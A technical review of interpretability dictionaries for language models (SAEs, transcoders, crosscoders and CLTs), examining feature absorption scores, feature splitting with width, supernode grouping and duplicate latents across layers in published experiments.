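Dvořák suggests that the SAE probably spreads capitalisation over several latents, which is closer to hedging than to absorption. The evidence is weak because the confidence intervals for 12 and 3 percent overlap slightly, capitalisation was the only non-spelling property with enough tokens for a reliable estimate, and all the SAEs came from one model family and one training recipe.

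A second result from the same work is more relevant to the scores below because it concerns spelling. As the model's accuracy at naming first letters rose from 53 to 97 percent, the ablation rate rose from 1.1 to 3.0 percent, while the projection score stayed at about 60 percent. The two measures may not use the same denominator, so the gap between them is hard to interpret. But because the projection score didn't change as the model got better at spelling, it is weak evidence about what the model does with the letter.

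### The comparison by Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose

The only published absorption scores for transcoders appear to be those of Paulo and colleagues. They trained dictionaries on the MLP blocks of several models:

- On Pythia-160M, they trained SAEs, transcoders and skip transcoders with 32,768 to 131,072 latents.
- On Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma-2-2B, they trained only SAEs and skip transcoders, with 131,072 latents in the main comparison.

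All of them used TopK, with k set to 32, 64 or 128 across the experiments, and each trained on 8 billion tokens of text. The loss was the squared error on the MLP output, with no auxiliary loss to revive dead latents. The SAEs reconstructed the MLP output from itself, so all three designs had the same target. Paulo and colleagues ran SAEBench's absorption test. They published in early 2025, before the full SAEBench paper, so they probably used the first version of the test, which had a 40 percent threshold.

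The scores vary enormously. These three layers show the range:

| Model and layer | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 18.1 | 82.9 | 45.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, layer 0 | 80.7 | not trained | 4.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 26.3 | not trained | 53.3 |

*Absorption score in percent; higher means more absorption.*

On the Pythia layer, the transcoder's absorption score was more than four times the SAE's. On the Llama layer, the skip transcoder's score was about a seventeenth of the SAE's. Across all the layers tested in the three models, the skip transcoder scored worse than the SAE in 11 of 18 comparisons. If each comparison were a coin toss, the skip transcoder would do at least this badly about 24 percent of the time, so the count doesn't show that either design is better.

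The error bars are also very wide, but they may be standard deviations across letters, which *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) lists among SAEBench's outputs. If so, they show how much the scores for individual letters differ, and the uncertainty in the average over 26 letters would be about a fifth as large. Neither figure shows how much the score would change if someone retrained the dictionary from a different random start. Newer work on SAEs has begun to check this variation. For example, *C²R* (2026), which proposes a training method to reduce absorption, gives 95 percent confidence intervals over five independent runs.

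In their introduction, Paulo and colleagues listed absorption among the things that transcoders improve. But in the results, they wrote that SAEs and transcoders have similar absorption behaviour and that the data are noisy. In the section on future work, they wrote that transcoders and skip transcoders "can exhibit it just as much as SAEs". The numbers support the two later statements, not the one in the introduction.

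### Why a tie was likely

The toy calculation predicts this result. There, the transcoder had an advantage over SAEs trained on the residual stream, but the SAEs in this comparison reconstructed the MLP output. If the block writes nothing in response to "starts with S", the SAE's target also lacks that direction. If parent and child both affect the output, absorption improves sparsity by the same amount in both designs. The two designs therefore have the same sparsity incentives, although the SAE reads the MLP output and the transcoder has to predict it from the input.

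Transcoders should have an advantage over residual-stream SAEs in particular, the kind that Chanin and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues studied. No published experiment appears to have compared absorption in the two on the same model and layer, at similar width and L0.

Skip transcoders have a different incentive, because the linear path can carry a parent's effect without using a latent. If this reduced absorption, their scores should be consistently lower, and they aren't. The score may also understate absorption in skip transcoders. Under the 40 percent rule, a token counts as absorbed only if some latent supplies that share of the letter's direction. If W_skip supplies most of it, no latent can reach the threshold, and the token doesn't count even if the letter's latent should have fired.

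More generally, the score fits transcoders poorly. SAEBench trains its probe on the residual stream and compares the probe's direction with the decoder vectors, which makes sense when the dictionary reconstructs the activation the probe is trained on. With a transcoder, the direction along which "starts with S" enters the block may have little to do with the direction the block writes in response. A probe trained on the block's input would be compared with output directions, while a probe trained on the output may have little letter information to use. Paulo and colleagues faced a similar problem with SAEBench's unlearning and concept erasure tests, which they left out because those tests need latents that contain all the information at a position.

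The choice of models and layers makes the scores harder to interpret. Paulo and colleagues scored the plain transcoder only on Pythia-160M, which Karvonen and colleagues considered a poor basis for tests of this kind. In Gemma-2-2B, they used layer 18, but Chanin and colleagues found that the model stops using the letter at the word itself just before that layer. Whatever the scores of 26.3 and 53.3 measure there is therefore unlikely to affect how the model spells.

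### What a score near zero means

At some layers, the SAEs scored close to zero. This could mean that their letter latents fire wherever they should, or that they have no letter latents and no single latent carried 40 percent of the letter's direction on any token. The second case could arise if the block's output contains little about spelling, or if the dictionary spreads the letter thinly over many latents. The skip transcoder's score of 4.7 on layer 0 of Llama 3.2 1B is ambiguous in the same way, and its linear path is another possible explanation.

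A missing letter latent can also produce a very high score. Suppose a dictionary has a latent for each common word starting with S but none for the letter itself. Step 3 still has to select something, so it might select the latent for "said". Adding another word latent would improve the classifier by less than the required 0.03, so the selection stops there. The "said" latent misses almost every other word starting with S, and on each of them the word's own latent carries the letter's direction. The score would be close to 100 percent, although the dictionary never had a general S latent that could develop holes. This extreme form of feature splitting is a possible explanation for the transcoder's score of 82.9 on Pythia.

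Whether a dictionary has letter latents depends heavily on its settings. Chanin and colleagues found that no Gemma Scope SAE matched the linear probe, and that the letter latents were cleanest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. At lower L0, the latents were precise but missed many words. At higher L0, they caught more words but also fired on wrong ones.

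Two checks would resolve most of the ambiguity:

- **Does the activation contain the letter?** *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) includes only letters for which the linear probe reaches an F1 above 0.6.
- **Does the dictionary have a latent for it?** In *Tree SAE* (2026), a latent counts as representing a letter only if its F1 is above 0.4.

The second check can use SAEBench's absorption test, which already records how well the single best latent identifies each letter, as Chanin and colleagues note in their work on hedging. A low absorption score and a high F1 for that latent would be good evidence that a transcoder has intact letter latents. If both were low, it would mean that the test had nothing to measure.

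### The claim that absorption does not appear

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) is more recent than the paper by Paulo and colleagues and reaches the opposite conclusion, though Shabalin worked on both. It reports that feature splitting and absorption, in the sense used by Chanin and colleagues, "do not appear in our transcoders by default", but that some changes to the training procedure can induce them. Its main subject is neuron features, which are latents that closely copy one MLP neuron.

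They make the claim in a single sentence of their related work section. An appendix on changes to training describes an evaluation they call "absorption". They assigned each latent to the MLP neuron whose input direction it matched best, and counted how often that neuron was among the 128 most active in its layer when the latent fired. The rate was 64 percent in their ordinary transcoder for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B and 63 percent in a Gemma Scope transcoder, compared with about 1 percent by chance. In a footnote, they distinguish this measure from feature absorption as Chanin and colleagues define it.

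Shabalin and Piotrowski's measure differs greatly from feature absorption. It rises when a specific latent fires only in cases where its parent neuron is active, whereas feature absorption occurs when the parent fails to fire in a specific case. A transcoder could score 100 percent on the measure even if every general latent failed to fire in some specific cases, or score low with no such failures. Even if the measure did capture absorption, it wouldn't support the claim, because they found strong "absorption" in the ordinary transcoders when using it.

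The paper's breakdown of computing costs lists this evaluation as its only absorption test and does not mention a first-letter test. The claim may rest on the researchers' experience with the dictionaries. That experience is some evidence, since they examined 13 open transcoders and trained many of their own, but absorption is easy to miss when reading a dictionary.

Some of their other results suggest that the conditions for absorption are present:

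- Transcoders have many highly specific latents. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the latent that best detected a phrase had that phrase in its strongest example 75.6 percent of the time.
- A typical neuron feature fired on about a third as many tokens as the neuron it copied. Some of the missing tokens may simply be weak activations below the latent's threshold, but others may have gone to more specific latents.
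- They noted anecdotally that transcoder latents don't tend to fire on every example in the cluster of neuron activations they seem to represent.

None of this shows absorption, but the same analysis could test for it. The test would check whether a more specific latent supplies the neuron's output direction on tokens where the neuron fires but its neuron feature doesn't.

One of Shabalin and Piotrowski's training methods shows how absorption could be induced. It gives each neuron 16 latents, which can fire only when that neuron is among the most active, and lets at most four of them fire at once. The latents then divide the neuron's activations into clusters. They note that one can view this as latents for the other clusters firing in cases where the neuron's strongest feature would otherwise fire.

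For now, the results of Paulo and colleagues deserve more weight than the later claim. They tested transcoders and SAEs trained on the same data for absorption and found it in both. The test is noisy and poorly suited to transcoders, but no published measurement of absorption supports the later claim.

### Nested transcoders, crosscoders and CLTs

For SAEs, the best-supported remedy for absorption is the nested (Matryoshka) loss. Karvonen and colleagues compared it with six other training methods across more than 200 SAEs. The differences were clearest on the residual stream of layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, in dictionaries with about 65,000 latents. At an L0 between 40 and 200, the nested SAEs had the best absorption scores. They and other hierarchical designs did roughly 30 to 40 percent better than the rest on absorption and on a test of removing unwanted correlations. Above an L0 of 200, the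 nested SAEs were often no better.

Absorption worsened for every method as the dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, but only slightly for the nested one. This matters for transcoders because researchers often train them with far more than 65,000 latents.

Paulo and colleagues suggested that nested training might help both SAEs and skip transcoders. Bussmann and colleagues describe two versions of the nested loss, one with fixed inner sizes and one that draws new sizes for every batch. By the toy calculation, both versions would help less with general concepts that have little effect on the block's output. No one appears to have published an absorption score for a transcoder with nested training, so it isn't known how much of the improvement carries over.

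The same is true of crosscoders and CLTs. Several recent papers would have been good places to measure absorption:

- Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, trained SAEs, transcoders, crosscoders and CLTs on eight language models, with the same training text and five random starts for each. They matched the number of active latents in the CLT to within 5 percent. They evaluated how latents in neighbouring layers correspond, how well the latents steer the model, and how well the dictionaries preserve its output.
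- Zhuo and colleagues evaluated their CLTs on reconstruction, the completeness of attribution graphs, training speed and scaling.
- Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, compared crosscoders on four models. Standard crosscoders did worse than separate SAEs at identifying labelled concepts. Absorption could contribute to this, since a latent with holes misses cases, but so could latents that never matched the concept.

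Compute is not a good explanation for the gap. Karvonen and colleagues ran the absorption test on an SAE with about 16,000 latents in 26 minutes, after 33 minutes of setup, on one consumer graphics card. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 already includes transcoders and CLTs for Gemma 3, so a first measurement would not require training new ones.

However, the test needs a separate probe and score for each layer of a crosscoder. A latent could then have the same gap in its activations at every layer but different scores, because the absorbing latent may encode the letter strongly at one layer and barely at another.

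For a CLT, both the search for a letter's latents and the sum of contributions along p have to include latents from every earlier layer too. The latent for "starts with S" may read at layer 0. If so, a test at layer 8 that considers only latents reading at layer 8 will make it seem that the letter has no latent there, or that a word latent has absorbed it.

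## Feature splitting as transcoders get wider

Separate latents for "l" and "L" are not a problem in the first-letter test, because adding them together recovers the letter. Splitting matters more in an attribution graph, where each latent is its own node and a researcher wants the same node to appear whenever the model uses the same mechanism.

### Why wider dictionaries split concepts

A merged latent lowers L0 whenever it replaces two active latents, and a wider dictionary has room for more merged latents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives an extreme toy case, in which a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower total loss than the best dictionary of two. This can happen because merging features that occur together reduces the L1 penalty. If two perpendicular features are present at strengths 3 and 4, one latent for each gives an L1 penalty of 7,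 but a single latent that points along their sum gives 5. With enough random directions in a small space, almost every combination of features will have a latent close to it.

The loss does not limit how far features split as width grows. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) points out that a dictionary of unlimited width would end up with one latent for each input-output pair in its training data. Such a dictionary would reconstruct all of that data without explaining any of it, so the best width has to be a compromise between accuracy and latents coarse enough to be interesting.

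Transcoders could split features less than SAEs because, as with absorption, one latent is enough for a concept if the MLP block responds to all its varieties in the same way. They could also split features more, because a latent's activation rises linearly with the strength of a concept, while the block's response can curve. Two latents, one for weak cases and one for strong ones, can fit a curve better than one latent can. An SAE reconstructs the activation itself, so it has no such curve to fit. No one appears to have measured which effect is larger.

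### Scattered mechanisms and the "during" test

Splitting can be useful when the aim is to find something specific. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. From ordinary text, they first thought one latent in their CLT represented "the sum ends in 5". On a full grid of addition problems, it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The narrow latent described the model's computation more accurately, because the model seems to look up such pairs before it works out the final digit of the sum.

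Feature splitting can complicate circuit tracing in two ways. The latents that a concept splits into may fire on different inputs, so that two graphs of the same mechanism have different nodes. They may also fire together, each carrying part of the effect. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) examines the second case for SAEs. If a latent holds only a fraction of a concept's direction, its measured connection to later components shrinks by the same fraction and may miss a fixed threshold. The paper offers this as one explanation for why fewer latents passed its test in Llama-3.1-8B than in Gemma-2-9B, whose dictionary was half as wide. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Pruning an attribution graph could also remove a split concept, since several weak nodes are easier to cut than one strong node.

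The clearest evidence of splitting in a CLT comes from a small test on Haiku. Many latents in Haiku's CLT push the model towards saying a particular word. Ameisen and colleagues came up with twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a "say 'during'" latent that was active on all twelve, but each latent they found fired on only some of them. The latents also appeared to become less general as the CLT grew.

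Requiring the same latent to fire on all twelve prompts is a strict test. If "say 'during'" had split into just two equally common latents, with one or the other firing at random on each prompt, the chance of passing would be 1 in 2,048. The test therefore shows that the concept has split, but not into how many latents. The trend with size is more informative, but the paper gives no figures for it. The paper also allows that each latent might represent something interpretable, such as a different kind of context in which one says "during".

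Some general latents remain. Haiku's CLT, for example, had latents for harmful requests in general, which received input from latents for many specific kinds of harm. A smaller CLT would probably have more general latents, but Ameisen and colleagues note that it would also capture less of the model's computation.

### Grouping latents into supernodes

The researchers work around this by grouping related latents by hand into "supernodes". For example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three latents fire on "Digital", responding to the word in different cases and contexts. For this prompt it only matters that the word starts with D, and all three have positive edges to the same later nodes, so the researchers treat them as one.

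They choose how to group latents based on the claim they want to make. Sometimes they group latents that fire in similar contexts, and sometimes latents with similar effects on the output or similar edges. They generally want the members to promote each other and push later nodes in the same direction. They also tried clustering latents automatically, by decoder vector or by connections in the graph, but neither method could produce all the groupings they needed.

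Grouping latents into supernodes makes a graph easier to read but hides differences between the latents in a group. To compute an edge between two supernodes, Ameisen and colleagues add up the input that each target latent receives from the source group. They then average over the target latents, giving more weight to those that receive more of their input from outside their own group. If one target latent gets 80 percent of its input from the source group, another gets none, and both get all their input from outside their own group, the edge is 40 percent, and the simplified graph no longer shows the difference between them. A supernode can also contain latents that only partly belong, such as a member of the "Michael Jordan" supernode that fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on Jordan.

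A more serious problem is that supernodes are specific to one prompt, and a different subset of the relevant latents may be active on the next. Supernodes labelled "say 'during'" in two graphs can have no latents in common, which makes it hard to tell whether the mechanism is the same. The validation experiments usually suppress or amplify a whole supernode, so they provide little evidence about whether each latent in it plays the role that the label suggests.

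Grouping by hand is also slow. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) report in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that annotating one graph can take one to two hours. They had GPT-5 mini describe each latent and then sort the descriptions into groups. They used transcoders for Gemma-2-2B and compared the results with 15 human-annotated graphs. Given a group's description, a language model picked out matching text samples with 82 to 84 percent accuracy for the automatic groups, 82 percent for the human ones and 55 percent for random ones.

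The group sizes also roughly indicate how many latents each concept is spread across. People grouped about 34 latents per graph into 6.6 supernodes, or about five each. When Patel and colleagues let the model group latents from the whole pruned graph, it placed 208 latents in 8.3 supernodes, or about 26 each. Most of the additional latents joined existing groups. This is consistent with heavy splitting, but some of the latents probably represent the same concept at different layers, and the counts don't distinguish these from split latents.

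In a second experiment, the model had to find the intermediate step in questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" It formed a supernode for that step (here, Texas) in 97 of 100 cases, and suppressing the supernode made the correct answer less likely. On arithmetic, however, the labels were too coarse to capture the structure that earlier work had found. The hand-labelled addition latents had the same weakness, because descriptions based on ordinary text merge latents that have different functions.

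Other methods group latents using more than their descriptions. *ADAG* (2026) clusters latents by what activates them and what they affect. Latents with similar inputs often have opposite effects on the output, and mixing them would weaken any experiment on the group, so *ADAG* penalises such groups. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups latents with the same role and the same name, such as those that peak on "Texas". It tests the groups by suppressing the latents for one entity and amplifying those for another. These methods change only the graphs, so the dictionary stays as fragmented as before.

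### A width sweep on Gemma 3 4B

Shabalin and Piotrowski provide the most detailed data on how transcoders change with width. They trained TopK transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with k = 64, at five widths from about 32,000 latents (32k) to about a million. At each width they trained two transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. A latent counts as recurring if the other transcoder has a latent whose encoder and decoder both have cosine similarity above 0.7 with its own. The idea is that a latent that reflects something real in the model should turn up in both runs.

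They also compared the latents with the block's own neurons. A neuron in this model multiplies two readings of the input, each made with a different vector, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. For each sign, it responds mainly to one input direction, which is either the sum or the difference of those two vectors. Counting each sign separately, the 10,240 neurons make 20,480 units. A latent is a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both match the same neuron, again with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in this sweep.

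| Width | Latents that recur in the second run | Neuron features | Share of activations from recurring latents | Neurons with a matching latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32k | 9,800 | 8,100 | 29.6% | 78.3% |
| 65k | 13,000 | 10,200 | 24.9% | 86.7% |
| 128k | 16,500 | 11,800 | 21.6% | 89.9% |
| 256k | 20,400 | 14,200 | 20.4% | 93.3% |
| 1M | 22,000 | 11,500 | 13.7% | 93.0% |

*The last column compares decoders only, so it is a looser match than the definition of a neuron feature.*

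The dictionary grew 32-fold, but the number of recurring latents only slightly more than doubled, so their share fell from about 30 percent of the narrowest dictionary to about 2 percent of the widest. Going from 256k to 1M added almost 800,000 latents but raised the number of recurring latents by only about 1,600. Most recurring latents were neuron features at every width except the largest, where just under half were.

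The number of neuron features fell from 14,200 to 11,500 between 256k and 1M, which suggests splitting. Shabalin and Piotrowski think that stronger competition between latents probably forced them to specialise, which weakened their match to any one neuron. The sweep doesn't measure splitting directly, which would require checking whether several latents in the wide transcoder divide up the tokens of one latent in the narrow transcoder.

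At moderate width, neuron features hardly split. In a Gemma Scope transcoder with 262,000 latents, the median matched neuron had two latents, typically one for each sign of its activation. This is good evidence for the paper's claim that splitting does not appear by default, but only for latents that copy neurons. The exceptions involve quantities that vary continuously. For example, two latents copied one neuron that tracks position in a line of text, and they peaked at slightly different positions.

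The researchers also trained a pair of TopK SAEs on the output of the same MLP block, with 262,000 latents and k = 64. Only 4.8 percent of their latents recurred, compared with about 8 percent for the transcoders. Predicting the block's output from its input, rather than reconstructing the output from itself, therefore made little difference to how much of the dictionary depends on the random initialization.

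### Finer concepts or traces of the random start

The hundreds of thousands of latents that neither copy a neuron nor recur could be finer concepts that the model uses, in which case splitting comes with capturing more detail. They could also be arbitrary directions that happen to reduce the error a little.

The best evidence for finer concepts comes from a test on two-word phrases, such as "social security". Shabalin and Piotrowski chose phrases whose words occur together far more often than chance predicts. For each phrase, they found the latent or neuron that best separated text containing the phrase from text containing only one of its words. Neurons separated the two fairly well, but the best neuron's top-activating example almost never contained the phrase, whereas the best latent's did about three-quarters of the time. A block with 10,240 neurons has too few to represent every common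 phrase with its own neuron, but a wide transcoder has enough latents to do so.

The result depends heavily on training, though. On Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 21.7 percent for a transcoder with nested training and 2.6 percent for an ordinary TopK transcoder, although both separated the text about equally well. The phrase test also covered only layers 0 to 5, while the width sweep used layer 22. The ordinary TopK transcoders in the sweep are the kind that did worst on phrases.

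On broader concepts, wide dictionaries had no such advantage. Across 113 classification tasks, such as detecting sentiment or toxicity, the best single neuron matched or beat the best single latent in every model tested. The gap narrowed when the classifier could combine several units. In Gemma-2-2B, the neurons' lead in AUC (the probability that a classifier ranks a true case above a false one) fell from 0.070 with one unit to 0.031 with 16. Feature splitting would produce this pattern, since one latent would catch only part of a split concept, but so would absorption.

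After training, neuron features in the TopK transcoders with 262,000 latents had turned completely away from their initial directions, but the other latents had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their initial encoder weights. Two unrelated directions in a 2,560-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Many of these other latents had barely moved, so what they respond to depends a good deal on their random initialization.

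A second experiment by Shabalin and Piotrowski, in which they initialized the encoders to neuron directions instead of random ones, supports this. After training, 92 percent of latents still had an encoder with a cosine similarity above 0.5 to some neuron, compared with 11 percent after a random start. The transcoder reached the same loss but trained faster. Two very different sets of latents can therefore describe the same block equally well, and the training objective does little to determine which one is learned.

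This may not extend to all transcoders, for two reasons. First, these TopK transcoders were trained on about half a billion tokens, compared with 8 billion in Paulo and colleagues' work, so rare latents may not have had enough examples to move. Second, the results differ under another activation rule. A JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 latents had 67,000 recurring latents but only 13,000 neuron features. At least 54,000 latents recurred without copying a neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain what they are. In that training setup, most latents that weren't dead had also moved well away from their starting directions. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's more general claim that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the block.

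When asked to translate the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B activated three neurons at layer 22. None was specific to red, and one also fired on "transparent". A TopK transcoder had three latents whose strongest examples contained only the word "red". Two of these latents combined several neurons and separated the red cases from the others. The transcoder represented "red" more cleanly than the neurons did, but it also split the concept, since one graph had several nodes for "red" at the same layer.

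The other case study concerns addition in Llama 3.1 8B, which earlier research had traced to 28 neurons at layer 18. In the wider of two open transcoders, 87 latents wrote to the same part of the output, and 63 of them aligned closely with those neurons. Removing the 63 lowered accuracy from 94.3 to 75.2 percent. Removing the other 24 alone had no noticeable effect, and the researchers suspect that they are artifacts of training. But removing all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6 percent, so the 24 evidently matter once the others are gone, which looks more like a shared mechanism than noise.

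Most likely, both explanations are partly right, in proportions that depend on the layer, the activation rule and the length of training. A latent that fails to recur may also be a real piece of a concept that the second run divided differently. Suppose a latent in one run reads only the parent concept, while the corresponding latent in the other run reads the parent plus one child minus a second child, all at equal strength. The cosine similarity between the two encoders is 1/√3, or about 0.58, so the test counts them as unrelated. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they did not investigate latents that only approximately co-occur between runs.

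### Matching latents that have split

A fairer comparison would allow one latent to correspond to several. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* does this with optimal transport, a method for finding the most efficient way to move a quantity from one set of places to another. The quantity here is energy, which for latent j is its average squared activation, E[z_j²], if decoder vectors have length one. Dividing each latent's energy by the dictionary's total gives shares that add up to one.

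A transport plan is a table with a row for each latent in the first dictionary and a column for each latent in the second. Each entry is the amount of energy that one latent passes to the other. Every latent on the left must give away exactly its share, and every latent on the right must receive exactly its share. The cost of pairing latent j with latent k depends on how similarly they fire on the same tokens:

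ρ = E[z_j z_k] / √(E[z_j²] E[z_k²])

cost = 2(1 − ρ)

The method picks the plan with the lowest total cost, plus a small penalty that makes the solution unique and easier to compute.

Suppose one dictionary has a single latent for a concept and the other has three, which share its direction but are never active on the same input. If the three carry 50, 30 and 20 percent of its energy, their similarities to it are the square roots of those shares, or about 0.71, 0.55 and 0.45. A method that finds only the nearest match would report the first and miss the other two. The transport plan divides the original latent's energy among all three in the same proportions, so the split is visible in one row.

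The total cost is less informative. In this example it is about 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 2, even though the two dictionaries produce identical reconstructions. A high cost could therefore mean that two dictionaries contain different concepts or that they divide the same concepts differently. In a full dictionary, other latents also compete for the same energy, so the rows are not always this clear.

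The paper gives a real example from two SAEs, each with 64 latents, for a model trained on children's stories. One latent in each SAE responds mostly to "mom", "dad" and "my". About 99 percent of the first latent's energy goes to the second, but this makes up only 55 percent of the second's energy, so the second seems to cover what the first does and a good deal more. The plan that assigns this energy doesn't establish that the shared part has the same meaning or the same effect on the model.

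In larger SAEs for three models, measured with this method, disagreement between runs was concentrated in weak latents. The strongest latents, which held half the energy, accounted for 16 to 29 percent of the total cost, while the weakest, with a tenth of the energy, accounted for 28 to 40 percent. This fits the transcoder results, where frequently active neuron features recurred and rarer latents mostly did not.

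All these experiments used SAEs of equal width, with at most 6,144 latents. The calculation needs only activations on the same tokens and the size of each latent's contribution, so it should also work for two transcoders of different widths. However, the full table for two dictionaries of a million latents each would have a trillion entries, which would be an obstacle. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) uses optimal transport differently. It represents each latent by the hidden states on which it fires, weighted by its activation, and uses the distances between these distributions to match latents across layers and compress circuits into supernodes.

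### Crosscoders of different widths

In a crosscoder, splitting at one layer can spread to others, just as absorption can. Suppose a model treats two kinds of bank alike in its early layers and distinguishes them only later. If the crosscoder has a separate latent for each kind, those latents split the concept at the early layers too, and a reader could conclude that the model tells them apart much earlier than it does.

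No one appears to have measured splitting directly in crosscoders of different widths. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) comes close. It varies the width up to an expansion factor of 8 (eight latents per activation dimension) and studies how strongly latents interact and how much of the model's performance depends on the dominant latent. Strong interaction doesn't establish splitting, though, because the two latents might be halves of one concept but might equally be two concepts that the model combines.

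The first-letter test is a simple place to start because its third step already determines how many latents a classifier needs to detect a letter. Running that step on a narrow and a wide crosscoder, layer by layer, would show whether the number grows with width. The same comparison would work for the transcoders in the width sweep.

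## Duplicate latents across layers

Some latents that researchers group into one supernode are copies of the same concept at different layers, because the residual stream carries information forward. Once a model has added a direction for "Texas", that direction can stay in the stream for many layers, and every dictionary trained on one of those layers needs its own latent for it.

### Thirteen latents for three features

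Lindsey and colleagues motivate crosscoders with an example in which separate SAEs on five layers use 13 latents to represent three features. Two features are present from layer L onwards. The MLP blocks at layers L+2 and L+3 combine them into a third feature, and all three are still present at layer L+4. The SAEs need ten latents for the first two features and three for the third. Most arrows in the resulting graph connect a latent to its own copy one layer later, and only the arrows into the third feature represent a computation. An ideal crosscoder needs only three latents, and its graph has only the two arrows into the third feature.

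Duplicate latents can also appear when several layers compute one feature together. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so neighbouring MLP blocks can work almost in parallel, each contributing part of the feature. Lindsey and colleagues call this cross-layer superposition. A dictionary trained on a single block describes only that block's part.

Removing the copies makes tracing easier. Suppose latent j reads layer 1 and writes to all later layers, and latent i, which reads layer 10, depends on what j writes there. A researcher can then trace i directly to j, without following a chain of copies through layers 2 to 9. When Lindsey and colleagues introduced the idea, they warned that this causal account probably differs from how the model computes.

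### What sharing latents saved

The first test compared one crosscoder, trained on all the residual-stream layers of an 18-layer model, with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, so the separate SAEs must have been learning a lot of the same structure repeatedly.

The crosscoder used fewer latents than the SAEs but needed about twice as much compute to reach the same loss, at least at large budgets. Each crosscoder latent has an encoder and a decoder vector at all 18 layers, so training a crosscoder takes as much compute as training 18 SAEs that each have as many latents as it does. In principle, researchers could train the SAEs with less compute and merge the duplicate latents afterwards, but SAE training is partly random, which makes the duplicates hard to match.

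Lindsey and colleagues also found that most latents had their longest decoder vector at one layer and shorter ones on either side. The lengths often fell so gradually that many latents still had substantial decoder vectors at most layers. The vectors' directions changed substantially across layers, though less than chance would predict. A method that looks for the same direction at every layer would therefore miss some copies of a feature. A crosscoder can match them because it only requires the feature to be present on the same inputs.

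Crosscoder designs that need less compute lost much of the benefit of the full design. When Lindsey and colleagues limited each latent to a window of neighbouring layers, the loss changed steadily with window size, and no small window captured most of the gain. Weakly causal crosscoders, whose latents each read from only one layer, used latents three to four times less efficiently than the full design.

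### Shorter paths in cross-layer transcoders

For cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), Ameisen and colleagues measured redundancy by the length of the paths in an attribution graph. They took the absolute value of every edge weight and rescaled the edges into each node to sum to one, which gives a matrix A. Each entry of Aⁿ is the total strength of all n-step paths between two nodes, where a path's strength is the product of its edge weights. Summing these entries for paths from the prompt's tokens to the predicted token shows how much influence comes through short paths and how much through long ones.

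On the analogy prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path length was 2.3 with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders, each with 10 million latents in total. The difference comes from duplicate latents, as in one per-layer path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. The CLT replaced this chain with latents at layer 1. Removing such chains also makes tracing more robust, because one missing copy in a long chain can cut a concept off from its origin.

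But in the per-layer graph, some Copenhagen latents also activated a Denmark latent, which started a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforced each other. The CLT graph lacked this chain, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model itself does this, the CLT graph misrepresents it.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has many more parameters than per-layer transcoders with the same number of latents, so a fair comparison should give the per-layer design more latents. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen et al., 2025) did this for GPT-2, using CLTs with about 33,000 latents per layer and per-layer transcoders with about 131,000. The CLTs still generally gave graphs that explained more at the same sparsity, but Lindsey and colleagues described the per-layer results as not dramatically worse.

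They also tested whether skip transcoders could provide the same benefit with less compute. The linear path of a skip transcoder passes an earlier latent's output through later blocks, which in principle lets that latent act on several layers as a CLT latent does. Skip transcoders improved reconstruction but not the graphs for GPT-2. On a small Llama model, the linear path seemed to help somewhat, though less than a CLT.

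Path length is an imperfect measure of quality because it falls both when a dictionary merges seven copies of a Copenhagen latent and when it leaves out a step that the model takes. Two lines of work from 2026, one on crosscoders and one on CLTs, question whether latents shared across layers describe what they appear to describe.

### Crosscoder latents that depend on one or two layers

Demou and colleagues asked how many layers actually determine whether a crosscoder latent is active. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on eight layers from the middle of each of four models, and scored each latent with a ratio they call coherence:

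coherence of latent i = Σ_ℓ S_{i,ℓ} / max_ℓ S_{i,ℓ}

S_{i,ℓ} measures how much latent i depends on layer ℓ. The ratio is 1 if everything depends on one layer and 8 if all eight layers matter equally. There are two versions:

- **Norm coherence** uses the length of the latent's decoder vector at layer ℓ.
- **Functional coherence** sets the activations of layer ℓ to zero at the crosscoder's input and uses the average relative change in the latent's activation.

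For example, if removing layer 5 changes a latent's activation by 80 percent and removing any other layer changes it by 10 percent, its functional coherence is 1.5/0.8, or about 1.9.

In a standard crosscoder for Pythia-410M, a small open model, the average norm coherence was above 7 but the average functional coherence was about 2. Judging by their decoder vectors, the latents seemed to span the network, but one or two layers determined most of each latent's activation.

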